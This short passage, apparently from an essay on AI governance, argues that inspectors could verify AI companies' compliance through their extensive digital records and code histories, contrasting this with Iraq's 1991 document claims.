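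Digital records are extensive because engineers need them to do their jobs. Research is difficult, as Scher notes, so people write down their ideas and experiments. Inspectors could not disprove Iraq's claim to have no documents from 1991, but an AI company that claimed to have no code history would be admitting to a violation or extraordinary incompetence. Deleting files is quicker than burning paper, but cloud providers, contractors and former colleagues may also have copies, and inspectors can question them too.
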